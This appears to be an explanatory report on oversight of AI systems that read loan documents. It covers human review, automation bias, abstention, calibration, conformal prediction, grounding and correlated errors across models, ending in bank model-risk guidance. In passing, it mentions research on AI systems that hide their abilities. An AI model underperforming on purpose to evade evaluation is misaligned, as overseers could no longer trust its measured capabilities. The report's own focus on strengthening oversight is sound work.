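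Suppose the bank's reviewers see only original loan agreements. If two loans have identical agreements but a later amendment changed the interest rate on one, the reviewers will give the same verdict on both. Even 180,000 clean results would not show whether the system takes amendments into account.

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a model that could solve few puzzles was better at judging a much stronger one when it had a critic's help, because the critique pointed to an inconsistency that the judge could then see. This result appears to contradict Mahran's argument, but the two are compatible if a judge with a critic counts as a different and sharper evaluator. On that reading, however, experiments of this kind could hardly refute the argument.

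The argument also leaves out how often indistinguishable cases occur. Unseen amendments might affect one loan in five or one in 10,000, and the bank's decision depends on which. An evaluator that makes finer distinctions can also be worse. The SWE-bench tests rejected correct code over a function name that did not matter. Mahran acknowledges that real perception is noisy and that nobody can test every pair of cases. The paper is mainly about AI systems that hide abilities, and it does not test its predictions about them.

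Its most practical result for the bank concerns sources of evidence that the AI system cannot influence. The borrower's payments are one such source, unlike the system's explanation of its own answer. If the system and the reviewer both read an interest rate as 5.2% but the borrower has been paying 5.7%, the mismatch reveals a problem that both missed in the document. Payments do not reveal debt limits, so the bank has no such check for them.

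## Using people to review output that is mostly right

The bank's reviewers have the loan agreement in front of them, so they can usually recognise a wrong figure if they look for it. They may still miss it, and they may miss more as errors become rarer. Suppose an update halves the system's error rate from 1% to 0.5%. The reviewers now find so little that their attention slips, and their catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. The share of figures that are wrong and get through is then the same as before:

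$$1\% \times 0.4 = 0.5\% \times 0.8 = 0.4\%.$$

The bank still acts on 800 wrong figures a year. If the catch rate fell below 20%, the update would leave the bank worse off.

Each error caught would also cost more. If it takes two minutes to check a figure, the reviewers spend about 6,700 hours a year checking all 200,000. Before the update they catch 1,200 errors in that time, or one every 5.6 hours. Afterwards they catch 200, or one every 33 hours. (These numbers are invented, including the fall in the catch rate.)

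### Why people miss errors they could recognise

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey of 230 US bank professionals in which 34% chose it as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements, more than any other answer. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told the magazine that people stop paying attention when a daily check never finds anything. If the bank's system met the 0.125% error limit, a reviewer who checked 200 figures a day would see an error about once every four days. At the stricter error rate allowed for debt limits, the whole department would see a wrong debt limit about once every six years.

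Experience doesn't necessarily help reviewers catch errors. Leigh Coney, a consultant whose work the magazine describes, points out that experts often judge work quickly by whether it fits a familiar pattern. AI output usually has the right structure and tone, so it passes that check even when a number is wrong.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people put in less effort when an AI made a confident prediction. This is often a sensible use of time, but it means confident errors get the least scrutiny.

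Reviewers may have too little time. Naito cites a study of patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and on average those patents are less likely to be valid.

### What reviewers caught in experiments

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; final version in the Harvard Data Science Review, April 2026) describes the experiment closest to the bank's task. The researchers recruited 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the answers themselves to control where the errors fell. Each worker checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which had a wrong answer.

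Workers caught 82% of errors that garbled the figure itself, for example by swapping digits, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors when they had to apply the task's rules to see that a figure did not qualify, even though the rules were on the screen. At the bank, an outdated interest rate is probably more like this last kind of error than like a swapped digit.

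The experiment also tested whether early impressions shape trust. The first three answers were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how the workers handled the next seven. That is some evidence against the idea that trust grows with each correct answer. But three answers are very few, and the bank's reviewers would see hundreds of correct figures in a row.

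*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people defer more to a machine than to a colleague. In the study, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student exercise marked 5 out of 10. A list beside it showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out that the mark should have been 8 or, in another version, 2. Half read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI had.

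When the mark under review was too low, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.38 points if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 if it was labelled as an AI's. That is a gap of about 14%, and the widely reported 22% adjusts for the teachers' characteristics. When the mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. The size of the remaining error seems more important than the label. Leaving the mark at 5 would have been wrong by three points, so about half of an obvious error remained after review under either label.

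The researchers suggest that teachers read harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because the researchers asked teachers about competence only after marking, and teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. Younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers seemed to defer most to the harsh AI, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

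In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten criteria. They then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They caught 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers counted, meaning that they clearly disagreed with the AI's score. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. They also rejected 10% of the AI's correct scores.

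That false alarm rate would be a serious problem at the bank. If reviewers caught 44% of its 2,000 errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct figures, they would flag 880 errors and 19,800 correct figures. Only about one flag in 23 would point to an error. At five minutes per flag, settling them all would take another 1,700 hours a year.

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they are at the bank, so the results do not measure how much the catch rate falls when errors are rare. The bank's reviewers might catch a smaller share of errors for that reason, although they would also know their documents better than online workers do.

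### When review makes a good answer worse

Reviewers can also do harm by changing an answer that was right. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a trial at Yale with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each worked with one of 13 language models or with none, and experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. On analytical and writing tasks, people working alone averaged 3.52, while people with a model averaged about 4.35, however strong the model was. The models' unedited answers ranged from about 3.3 for weak models to over 6 for the strongest. People therefore improved the weaker models' answers, but their work with the strongest models scored well below those models' unedited answers.

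This was not a test of formal review, because participants used a chatbot to do a task and could ignore its answer, whereas a reviewer starts with a finished answer and has to decide whether to accept it. The incentives may also have affected the result, because any grade of 5 or higher earned the same bonus. The pattern isn't universal either, since Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), an earlier trial with 300 professional translators, found that stronger models did raise the quality of their work.

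Doctors can also make poor use of good advice. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, interviews Alex Moehring about an experiment with over 225 radiologists. Working alone, the AI read chest X-rays more accurately than about three quarters of them, but seeing its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average. They did better when the AI was confident, particularly that a patient was healthy, but worse than without AI when it was uncertain. Moehring says the radiologists gave the AI's assessments too little weight and also treated them as independent evidence, although they were based on the same X-rays the radiologists had read.

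The AI in that experiment gave its actual estimate, whereas *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested advice that was systematically wrong. Participants sorted images by their mix of dark and light cells, a task so easy that they made almost no mistakes on most images. On the one type of image where the AI's advice was biased, the paper reports that people with the AI made more errors than people without it. The hospital should therefore compare its staff's decisions with and without the dose assistant, because measuring only the assistant's accuracy would miss both effects.

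### Paying people to stay alert

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that keeping reviewers vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate. Reviewers have to make an effort on every answer, but that effort is useful only when the answer is wrong. A firm might therefore rationally delay a better system, stop reviewing, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises this "human-AI contracting paradox".

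A simple version of the model shows why. Suppose a reviewer chooses a catch rate $c$, and that the effort this takes costs the reviewer $kc^2/2$ per figure, where $k$ measures how tiring the work is. The bank pays $R$ for every figure that is right after review. With an error rate of $e$, the reviewer's effort raises the expected pay by $Rec$. The reviewer does best by choosing $c = Re/k$, so the bank has to pay

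$$R = \frac{kc}{e}.$$

To keep the catch rate at 60%, the bank would have to double the pay per figure each time the error rate halved, for example from $60k$ at an error rate of 1% to $120k$ at 0.5%.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay depends only on whether the final answers are correct, and the employer cannot fine anyone, the pay needed to sustain any given effort grows without limit as the error rate $e$ approaches zero. This holds for any such payment scheme, but for complicated schemes they prove only that the required pay grows at least as fast as the logarithm of $1/e$, which is much slower than doubling each time the error rate halves.

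One proposal is to plant errors and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If the bank plants an error in a share $\rho$ of figures and pays a bonus $b$ for each correction, the reviewer chooses a catch rate of $c = \rho b/k$. The bank's expected cost per figure is $\rho bc = kc^2$, or $0.36k$ for a 60% catch rate. This cost does not depend on the system's own error rate, so it stays the same as the system improves. The scheme works only if reviewers cannot distinguish planted errors from real ones.

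The main weakness of both arguments is the assumption that reviewers weigh only pay against effort. Salaried staff may also care about their careers or the borrower. The Wharton summary responds that professional norms alone won't sustain attention, which is plausible but not a measured result. Beck and colleagues tested a bonus and found no meaningful effect on accuracy. But the bonus was only £0.75 for the top tenth of workers, and extra effort may not have been able to fix the rule-based errors.

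Money also can't buy more attention than the reviewers have hours for. Naito writes this limit as

$$V \times L \leq C,$$

where $V$ is the number of items, $L$ the time each one needs, and $C$ the reviewers' total time. Three reviewers with 1,500 working hours each could give the bank's 200,000 figures 81 seconds apiece instead of two minutes. Naito adds that a more accurate system doesn't reduce every part of the work. Reviewers still have to work out what kind of statement they are reading and act on the answers they accept. Time spent judging the answers may fall, but largely because people check less.

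### Ways to improve review

The hours in this table are illustrative and based on an assumed five minutes per figure for reading an agreement without seeing the system's answer, as in the earlier testing example.

| Arrangement | Figures | Minutes each | Hours a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check every figure | 200,000 | 2 | 6,700 |
| Check every figure, with 4,000 planted errors added | 204,000 | 2 | 6,800 |
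| Check every figure, at no more than 20 an hour | 200,000 | 3 | 10,000 |
| Read every figure before seeing the system's answer | 200,000 | 5 | 16,700 |
| Read only debt limits before seeing the system's answer | 10,000 | 5 | 830 |
| Check only the riskiest fifth of figures, thoroughly | 40,000 | 10 | 6,700 |

**Planting errors** is the most direct way to measure reviewers' catch rate, and Dong and colleagues' experiment shows that it works with experienced people. If the bank plants 400 errors and reviewers catch 60% of them, their true catch rate is probably within five percentage points of 60%. To show that reviewers catch at least 95% of wrong debt limits, the bank could use the rule of three, planting 60 wrong limits and requiring reviewers to catch them all.

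The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If the bank planted only swapped digits, it might measure a catch rate like the 82% in the emissions study, even though reviewers might catch superseded rates far less often. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the system has made in the past, if there are enough of them. Planting also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert. With 4,000 planted errors a year and a real error rate of 0.5%, reviewers would meet about five times as many errors as before. The measured catch rate might then hold only while the planting continues. The bank must also correct every planted error, including those that reviewers miss.

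**Judging first** means that reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's. Dong and colleagues had experts rate videos this way. When the AI's scores were unaltered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw those scores. A second look may explain some of the gain, because no comparison group rated the videos twice without AI. The improvement also shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when the reference answers excluded the AI's comments. A more practical advantage is that the expert's own score stands unless they change it, whereas in ordinary review a missed error goes straight into the record. The experts kept their own score in 79% of the cases with a planted error. But reading everything first takes as much work as doing the task by hand, so the bank might do it only for debt limits.

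**Sampling by risk** directs reviewers' hours to where errors are likely or severe. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, who would also see its prediction. Giving people AI help on the other cases as well added almost nothing. Their AI was a classifier that reported a probability, which may separate right answers from wrong ones better than many language models' stated confidence does. The bank could instead select figures by visible features, such as poor scans and amended agreements. If a fifth of its figures contained 70% of the errors, and a ten-minute check caught 85% of those, reviewers would catch about 60% of all errors in the same hours as now. Debt limits should be in the reviewed group even when they look easy, and a small random sample of the remaining figures would show whether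 the bank had chosen the group well.

**Time limits and rotation** are meant to prevent rushing and habit. A cap of 20 figures an hour would allow three minutes per figure and add 3,300 hours a year. In the emissions study, total time had almost no correlation with accuracy before adjusting for other differences between workers. After adjustment, workers who took longer missed fewer errors but also wrongly flagged more correct answers. Coney recommends rotating reviews among teams, naming a weekly "AI skeptic" and sometimes bringing in outside experts. Until new reviewers learned the bank's documents, they might miss errors that depend on its rules.

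Small changes to the task can also affect how many errors reviewers catch. When workers in the emissions study had to type the correct value after flagging an error, they accepted more wrong answers but raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy did not suffer. If the bank can handle the extra false alarms, it could let reviewers flag a figure with one click and have somebody else correct it. It might also have its more sceptical staff check debt limits, because workers with a lower opinion of AI missed fewer errors, though they also flagged more correct answers.

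An even easier measure is to warn reviewers that AI makes errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 93% of people who received information about AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who did not receive it. But people can notice some errors and still miss most of them. Dong and colleagues told their experts to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, and the experts still missed 56% of the planted errors. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail.

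### Where review helps

Review clearly helps when the reviewer can compare the answer with the evidence. In the emissions study, workers who were not specialists caught most of the wrong digits and misplaced figures in about a minute per table. People also improved the weaker models' work in Merali's Yale trial. Those models and people scored about the same when working separately, and higher when working together.

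Reviewers are also useful when they have information the system lacks. A nurse who can see that the patient is a child may stop an adult dose that the assistant quoted correctly. Moehring suggests designing AI tools to focus on information people are likely to overlook, instead of repeating what people already see.

The workers in the emissions study caught only 82% of the easiest errors, even though more than half the answers were wrong. The bank needs its reviewers to catch 95% at its current error rate. If they caught 82% of every kind of error, 360 errors a year would still get through. To meet the bank's limit of 100 at that catch rate, the system's own error rate would have to fall to about 0.28%.

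## Building the system so that errors are withheld or caught

Better review alone is unlikely to bring the bank's undetected errors down to its limit of 100 a year. The bank can also change the system around the model, so that fewer wrong figures reach anyone who might act on them. The easiest change is to choose which work to give the model, before any engineering begins.

### Choosing the tasks

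Reading loan documents can mean copying an interest rate from a standard agreement or deciding whether a borrower has broken the agreement's terms, and a system may be good at one and poor at the other. A single benchmark score doesn't show which task the system is good at. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) propose to rate both AI systems and tasks on the same list of abilities and compare the ratings.

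They listed 18 abilities, such as working memory, language and planning, and had two AI models rate how much of each ability some 19,500 benchmark questions demand. The models disagreed too much about two of the abilities, so the researchers dropped those and merged the rest into eight groups. A statistical model then estimates a system's level in each group from the questions it passes and fails. For the tasks, 410 employees picked the five most important activities in their jobs and divided 100 points among the abilities each activity needs most. If $\theta_k$ is the system's level in ability $k$ and $w_k$ is that ability's share of the points, the system's suitability for the activity is

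$$S = \prod_k \theta_k^{\,w_k}.$$

The six systems profiled, all from Google and OpenAI, were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about actions and objects.

The score ranks candidates but has no pass mark, because the points show how important an ability is to the task, not how much of it the task needs. Suppose a task puts 90% of its weight on language, where a system's level is 100, and 10% on working out which amendment is in force, where its level is 1. The system still scores 63, even though it would probably misread most amended agreements. Nearly all the activities in the survey also drew on the same few abilities, so the scores may distinguish between systems better than between tasks. Prunty and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents, not real work, and offer it as a way to choose what to pilot.

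In the pilot, the bank can measure the system's errors by document type and have staff process the types it handles worst. This division of work usually fails later, when people start giving the system documents that the pilot left out. An ordinary program that rejects unapproved document types before they reach the system would prevent much of this.

### Referring the doubtful cases

*Abstention* means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when an error is likely. Two numbers describe it. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system answers, and the second number is the error rate among those answers. For $N$ questions with $C$ correct and $E$ wrong answers, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives them as

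$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{error rate among answered cases} = \frac{E}{C+E}.$$

Suppose the bank ranks its 200,000 figures by how doubtful they are and refers the most doubtful 20% to its staff. If those 40,000 figures contain 1,700 of the 2,000 errors (85%), the other 160,000 contain 300. The error rate among answered cases then falls from 1% to 0.19%, at 80% coverage.

Someone still has to correct the 1,700 errors among the referred figures. About 4.25% of those figures are wrong, and a clerk with a 5% error rate who read them all from scratch would make 2,000 errors, more than the system did. Referral therefore helps only if people do better than the system on the hard cases it refers.

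Withholding answers also depends on ranking them well by how likely they are to be wrong. Withholding 20% of figures at random would remove 400 wrong answers but leave the error rate among the rest at 1%. Because a supplier can always report fewer wrong answers by answering less, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares systems at equal coverage, meaning that each answers the same share of questions.

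Language models often rank their own answers by confidence much worse than the example assumes. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that a Qwen model got 43.9% of its English questions wrong, and 38.6% of those that remained after the least confident fifth was withheld. The withheld fifth held about 30% of the errors, whereas a perfect ranking would have put 46% there. On a different set of questions in Arabic, the least confident fifth held about 25% of the errors, not much more than the 20% expected by chance.

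Asking a model to check its own answer can improve the ranking on some tests but not on others. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small Qwen model could answer only 0.9% of the questions in one science test with its error rate held at 10%. Self-checking raised that to 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, a simple score based on the model's own probabilities worked better than self-checking.

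For documents, evidence from outside the model seems more useful than the model's own confidence. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff at the Singaporean bank OCBC, tested two models on invoices and advertising orders. The models stated higher confidence in a right value than in a wrong one only 55% to 74% of the time. Combining other evidence, such as whether the print was legible, whether the value stood where similar documents put it and whether a second model agreed, raised this figure to between 91% and nearly 100%. With an error limit of 10%, the system could accept 49% to 72% of values without review, compared with at most 7% using the models' own confidence. But the bank's limit is 0.125%, 80 times stricter, and meeting it would leave far fewer values to accept.

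### Measuring calibration

If the bank wants to read a stated confidence of 99% as a probability, it needs to measure calibration as well as ranking. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap across the confidence bands described earlier, with larger bands counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where band $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ answers.

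The Brier score instead compares the stated confidence in each answer with the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squared differences. The squared difference is 0.98 for a wrong answer given with 99% confidence and 0.36 for one given with 60% confidence. A lower score is better, although Princeton's leaderboard reverses the scale.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was right 76% of the time. A model with the same accuracy would score 0.182 if it assigned 76% confidence to every answer, so Opus's confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 at 55% accuracy. It would have scored better, at about 0.247, by assigning 55% confidence to every answer.

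A model that is well calibrated on complete questions may be poorly calibrated when information is missing. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on medical questions with details left out. GPT-5's confidence stayed slightly below its accuracy, but GPT-4o was overconfident throughout, and a Mistral model that was right about half the time remained almost certain of its answers. A nurse who forgets to enter a child's weight would want the dose assistant to ask for it, but would get no warning from the confidence score of a model like Mistral's.

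### Conformal prediction, step by step

*Conformal prediction* uses such scores to produce a list of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the correct one at a rate the user chooses in advance. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. For example, if the hospital's assistant chooses among a few standard doses, the hospital could require the list to include the right one at least 90% of the time.

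1. The hospital collects 999 questions with known correct doses.
2. For each question, it subtracts the probability the model gave to the correct dose from 1. A high score means the model rated the correct dose as unlikely.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest as its threshold. Suppose this is 0.7.
4. For a new question, it lists every dose that scores 0.7 or less, meaning every dose to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%.
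5. If the list has exactly one dose, the assistant shows it. Otherwise a pharmacist decides.

The guarantee covers the first four steps. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 999, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the first 900 at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces longer lists and more work for the pharmacist.

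The 90% is an average over all questions, so the lists could miss the right dose far more often for children than for adults. It also applies to the lists, not to the single doses that the assistant shows. If half the lists contain only one dose and all the failures are among those, 20% of the doses shown are wrong.

The bank needs to keep the error rate among the figures it accepts below a set limit, and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method for this. The bank would try different cut-offs on figures with known answers, calculate an upper bound on the error rate at each, and choose the cut-off that accepts the most figures while keeping the bound below its limit. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is below 0.125% again takes at least 2,400 accepted figures without an error.

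### How the guarantee breaks

Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, looked for failures of this kind of guarantee in 13,859 values that Claude Sonnet 5 read from 800 receipts. Automatic scoring marked only 49% of the values correct, which made the test hard. The target was an error rate of 10% among accepted values.

Values from the same receipt tended to be wrong together, which cut the effective sample size roughly in half. Using the same receipts to build the confidence score and set the cut-off raised the error rate to 12.7%. Using separate receipts for each lowered the average error rate to 9.6% while accepting about 32% of values, but the rate still exceeded 10% in nearly half of the random splits of the data. The strictest version, which treats each receipt as one case, accepted only 6% of values.

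The guarantee also breaks when the system receives new kinds of input. Lin and colleagues set thresholds on one exam subject and tested them on another, using 272 ordered pairs of subjects and 16 older open models. Every model fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half. A bank makes the same kind of switch when it sets its cut-off on corporate loans and then adds mortgages.

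The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature and the precision with which the computer stores the model's numbers. Operators often reduce this precision to save memory. Across eight small models on one benchmark, the lists contained the right answer 90.2% of the time on average when the settings matched those used to set the threshold, and 63.9% when they didn't. A supplier could make such a change without treating it as a new version.

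Both papers offer a fix. Doula and Mühlhäuser set a threshold for every combination of settings and use the most cautious one, but this works only for settings somebody thought to include. Lin and colleagues give more weight to past questions that resemble the new ones, which requires a batch of the new questions but not their answers. Both fixes produce longer lists, and so more referrals.

### Tying answers to their sources

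*Grounding* an answer means linking it to a passage that supports it. The bank's system would report an interest rate with the page and clause it came from. Software can then check that the passage exists and supports the answer. A longer answer, such as advice on a dose, must first be split into separate claims. The software tests each claim against its passage, often using a second model to judge whether the claim follows from the passage, and withholds the claims that fail.

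Gurram found that values with a located source were right about 35 percentage points more often than values without one. But on a set of scanned forms, the software located a source for 82.5% of values and only 67.6% of all values were correct, so at least 14.9% had a source and were still wrong. Automatic scoring may overstate this somewhat, because three people who audited a sample of accepted receipt values found that it had marked some correct values as errors.

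A number can appear in the document but mean something other than what the system reports. In a loan agreement, 5% might be the interest rate, a late-payment charge or an arrangement fee. Gurram lowers a value's score in proportion to the number of places it matches, and Jin and colleagues check whether it appears where the same item appeared in similar documents. The position check carried about half the weight in their combined score, but it has few similar documents to compare against when a borrower's lawyers use a new template. Neither check would detect that a later amendment had replaced an accurately quoted clause.

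### Asking a second model

Another model can read the same document, and the bank can look into any figure on which the two disagree. How much this helps depends on *correlated errors*, which are errors that both models make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. If each model has an error rate $e$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e).$$

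If two models each err on 2% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.04% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 1.02%, about 25 times as many. The second model is then wrong on just over half of the cases the first gets wrong, and if both give the same wrong answer, comparing their answers does not reveal the error.

Measured correlations are often this high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one group of benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The wrong answers of more accurate models matched more often. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56,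 and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Adding more models doesn't solve this. The correction for figures from one agreement applies here too, so $k$ models with equal pairwise correlation $\rho$ are worth only about $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, which is also the task in a grounding check. The average correlation among the models was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. People also disagree about some of these sentences, so a few of the errors may be matters of opinion.

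Buying from a different company helps less than one might expect. Hossain's team found about the same correlation between leading models from different providers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by their responses. After subtracting the shared wrong answers expected by chance, the least similar pairs had about half as many as the most similar pairs. Differences in the responses' meaning did not predict this excess.

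A weaker but different model may therefore be a better second reader, provided the bank doesn't let it overrule the first. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so for about five in six of the best model's errors, another model gave the correct answer. Checking for disagreement among the models would have flagged those errors, along with many correct answers.

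The bank could also compare readings made by different methods. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), by Kumar of the software company Perfios, compares two readings of each invoice. One tends to invent values for missing fields, and the other tends to overlook fields that don't stand out. About 26% of all values were wrong, but only 0.9% of those in the highest confidence band were, which is still seven times the bank's limit.

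### Fixed rules around the model

Ordinary software can catch some errors with certainty, because it applies the same rule every time. Jin and colleagues check that dates and currency codes exist, that the net amount plus tax equals the total, and that an international bank account number passes its checksum (the number, once rearranged, must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 97). The engineering firm can recalculate every load in a conventional program and compare the results.

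These rules miss errors that look plausible. A range check that accepts interest rates between 0% and 20% will reject 52% but accept 5.7% when the correct rate is 5.2%. A maximum adult dose does not protect a child unless the rule also uses the patient's age or weight. Recalculating a load repeats any mistake in the input, such as the wrong span for a beam. In Jin's study, the rules and the second model's agreement together carried only about an eighth of the weight in the combined score.

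Rules matter more when the system can act. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but giving it no more authority than an untrusted network account. The bank's system might be allowed to read agreements and propose figures, but not to change the ledger or write to borrowers. Separate software that the agent cannot override should enforce these limits, because an instruction in the prompt is only more text for the model to process.

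When a check fails, the system also needs a safe fallback. The bank can leave the field blank until someone reads the agreement, and the load assistant can treat the beam as unapproved. Entering "no debt limit" by default would turn every failed check into a possible severe error. Fallbacks fail when too many cases need them. If a batch of poor scans doubled referrals from 40,000 to 80,000, the bank might be tempted to loosen the cut-off when the system was least reliable.

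### Three layers at the bank

Suppose the bank combines referral, fixed rules and a second model. All the rates below are invented.

- The system reads 200,000 figures and gets 2,000 wrong. It refers the most doubtful 40,000, which hold 1,700 of the errors.
- Fixed rules stop 30% of the 300 errors left, or 90. They also stop 0.5% of the correct figures, or about 800.
- The second model repeats half of the remaining 210 errors and disagrees on the other 105. It also disagrees on 1% of the correct figures, or about 1,600.
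- Staff spend ten minutes on each figure that any layer has stopped. They find 85% of the errors, correct them all and introduce none.
- The bank acts on everything else without review.

Staff would check about 42,600 figures in 7,100 hours, slightly more than the 6,700 hours they spend now. They would miss 284 of the 1,895 errors sent to them. With the 105 that no layer stopped, 389 errors would go undetected, about half of today's 800.

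| Change to one assumption | Undetected errors a year |
|---|---:|
| None | 389 |
| Staff find 95% of the errors sent to them | 200 |
| Staff find only 60% | 863 |
| The referred fifth holds only 60% of the errors | 538 |
| The second model repeats 80% of the errors it sees | 443 |
| Fixed rules stop only 10% of the errors they see | 415 |

If staff were no better at finding errors than they are today, the new design would be worse than the present one, because nobody would review the accepted figures. Even if staff caught every error in the figures they did review, 105 errors would remain, just over the limit of 100. To meet that limit with the other assumptions unchanged, the system's own error rate would have to fall to about 0.26%.

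The bank also has to measure each rate on the errors that earlier layers let through. If it tested the second model on all 2,000 errors, the model would catch many that referral had already caught, and the errors that referral missed are likely to be harder to catch. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports signs that models from different companies share some of their confident errors, although the test was small and the result was not statistically significant. If that holds for loan documents, the assumption that the second model repeats only half of the remaining errors is too optimistic.

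Debt limits need separate treatment. The system gets 20 of them wrong a year. If the three layers and the staff worked as well on these as on other figures, about four errors a year would go undetected, when the most allowed is one every ten years. The bank could have two clerks read all 10,000 debt limits without seeing the system's answers, which would take about 1,700 hours. If each clerk had a 5% error rate, all errors were independent and the bank settled every disagreement correctly, at most one wrong debt limit would get through every 20 years. But if each clerk repeated half of the system's errors, independently of the other clerk, five would get through every year.

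## Requirements in banking

The bank set its own limit of 100 undetected errors a year, and US bank supervisors are unlikely to give it a different one, because they do not specify how accurate a model must be. They describe how a well-run bank decides that for itself, has someone independent test the model, and keeps checking it in use. Banks call this model risk management.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in 2011. It was the main US guidance on model risk management until 17 April 2026, when the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and they promise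 not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

### How banks govern models

A bank usually keeps an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, detailed enough to show the risk of each model and of all of them together. It then judges each model's *materiality*, which depends on how much business relies on the model and on the model's purpose. If a model is immaterial, the bank may do little more than list it and watch for changes that would make it material.

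Material models need what the agencies call *effective challenge*, which is critical review by experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get the model changed. To meet that description, the experts must be able to delay the launch if they find a serious fault.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use and has three parts. A conventional credit model, which estimates the chance that a borrower will default, shows how they differ:

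- **Conceptual soundness** concerns the design. Validators ask whether the chosen inputs should predict default, and whether the data came from similar borrowers.
- **Outcome analysis** compares the model's output with what happened. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 2% of them should have defaulted.
- **Ongoing monitoring** looks for signs that the model is getting worse as customers, products or markets change.

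The agencies refer to "established performance thresholds" but leave each bank to set its own. A model that misses its threshold may need adjusting or rebuilding. The agencies also warn that an accurate model can still be risky if a bank uses it for the wrong purpose, which reflects the earlier distinction between verification and validation.

### What footnote 3 leaves out

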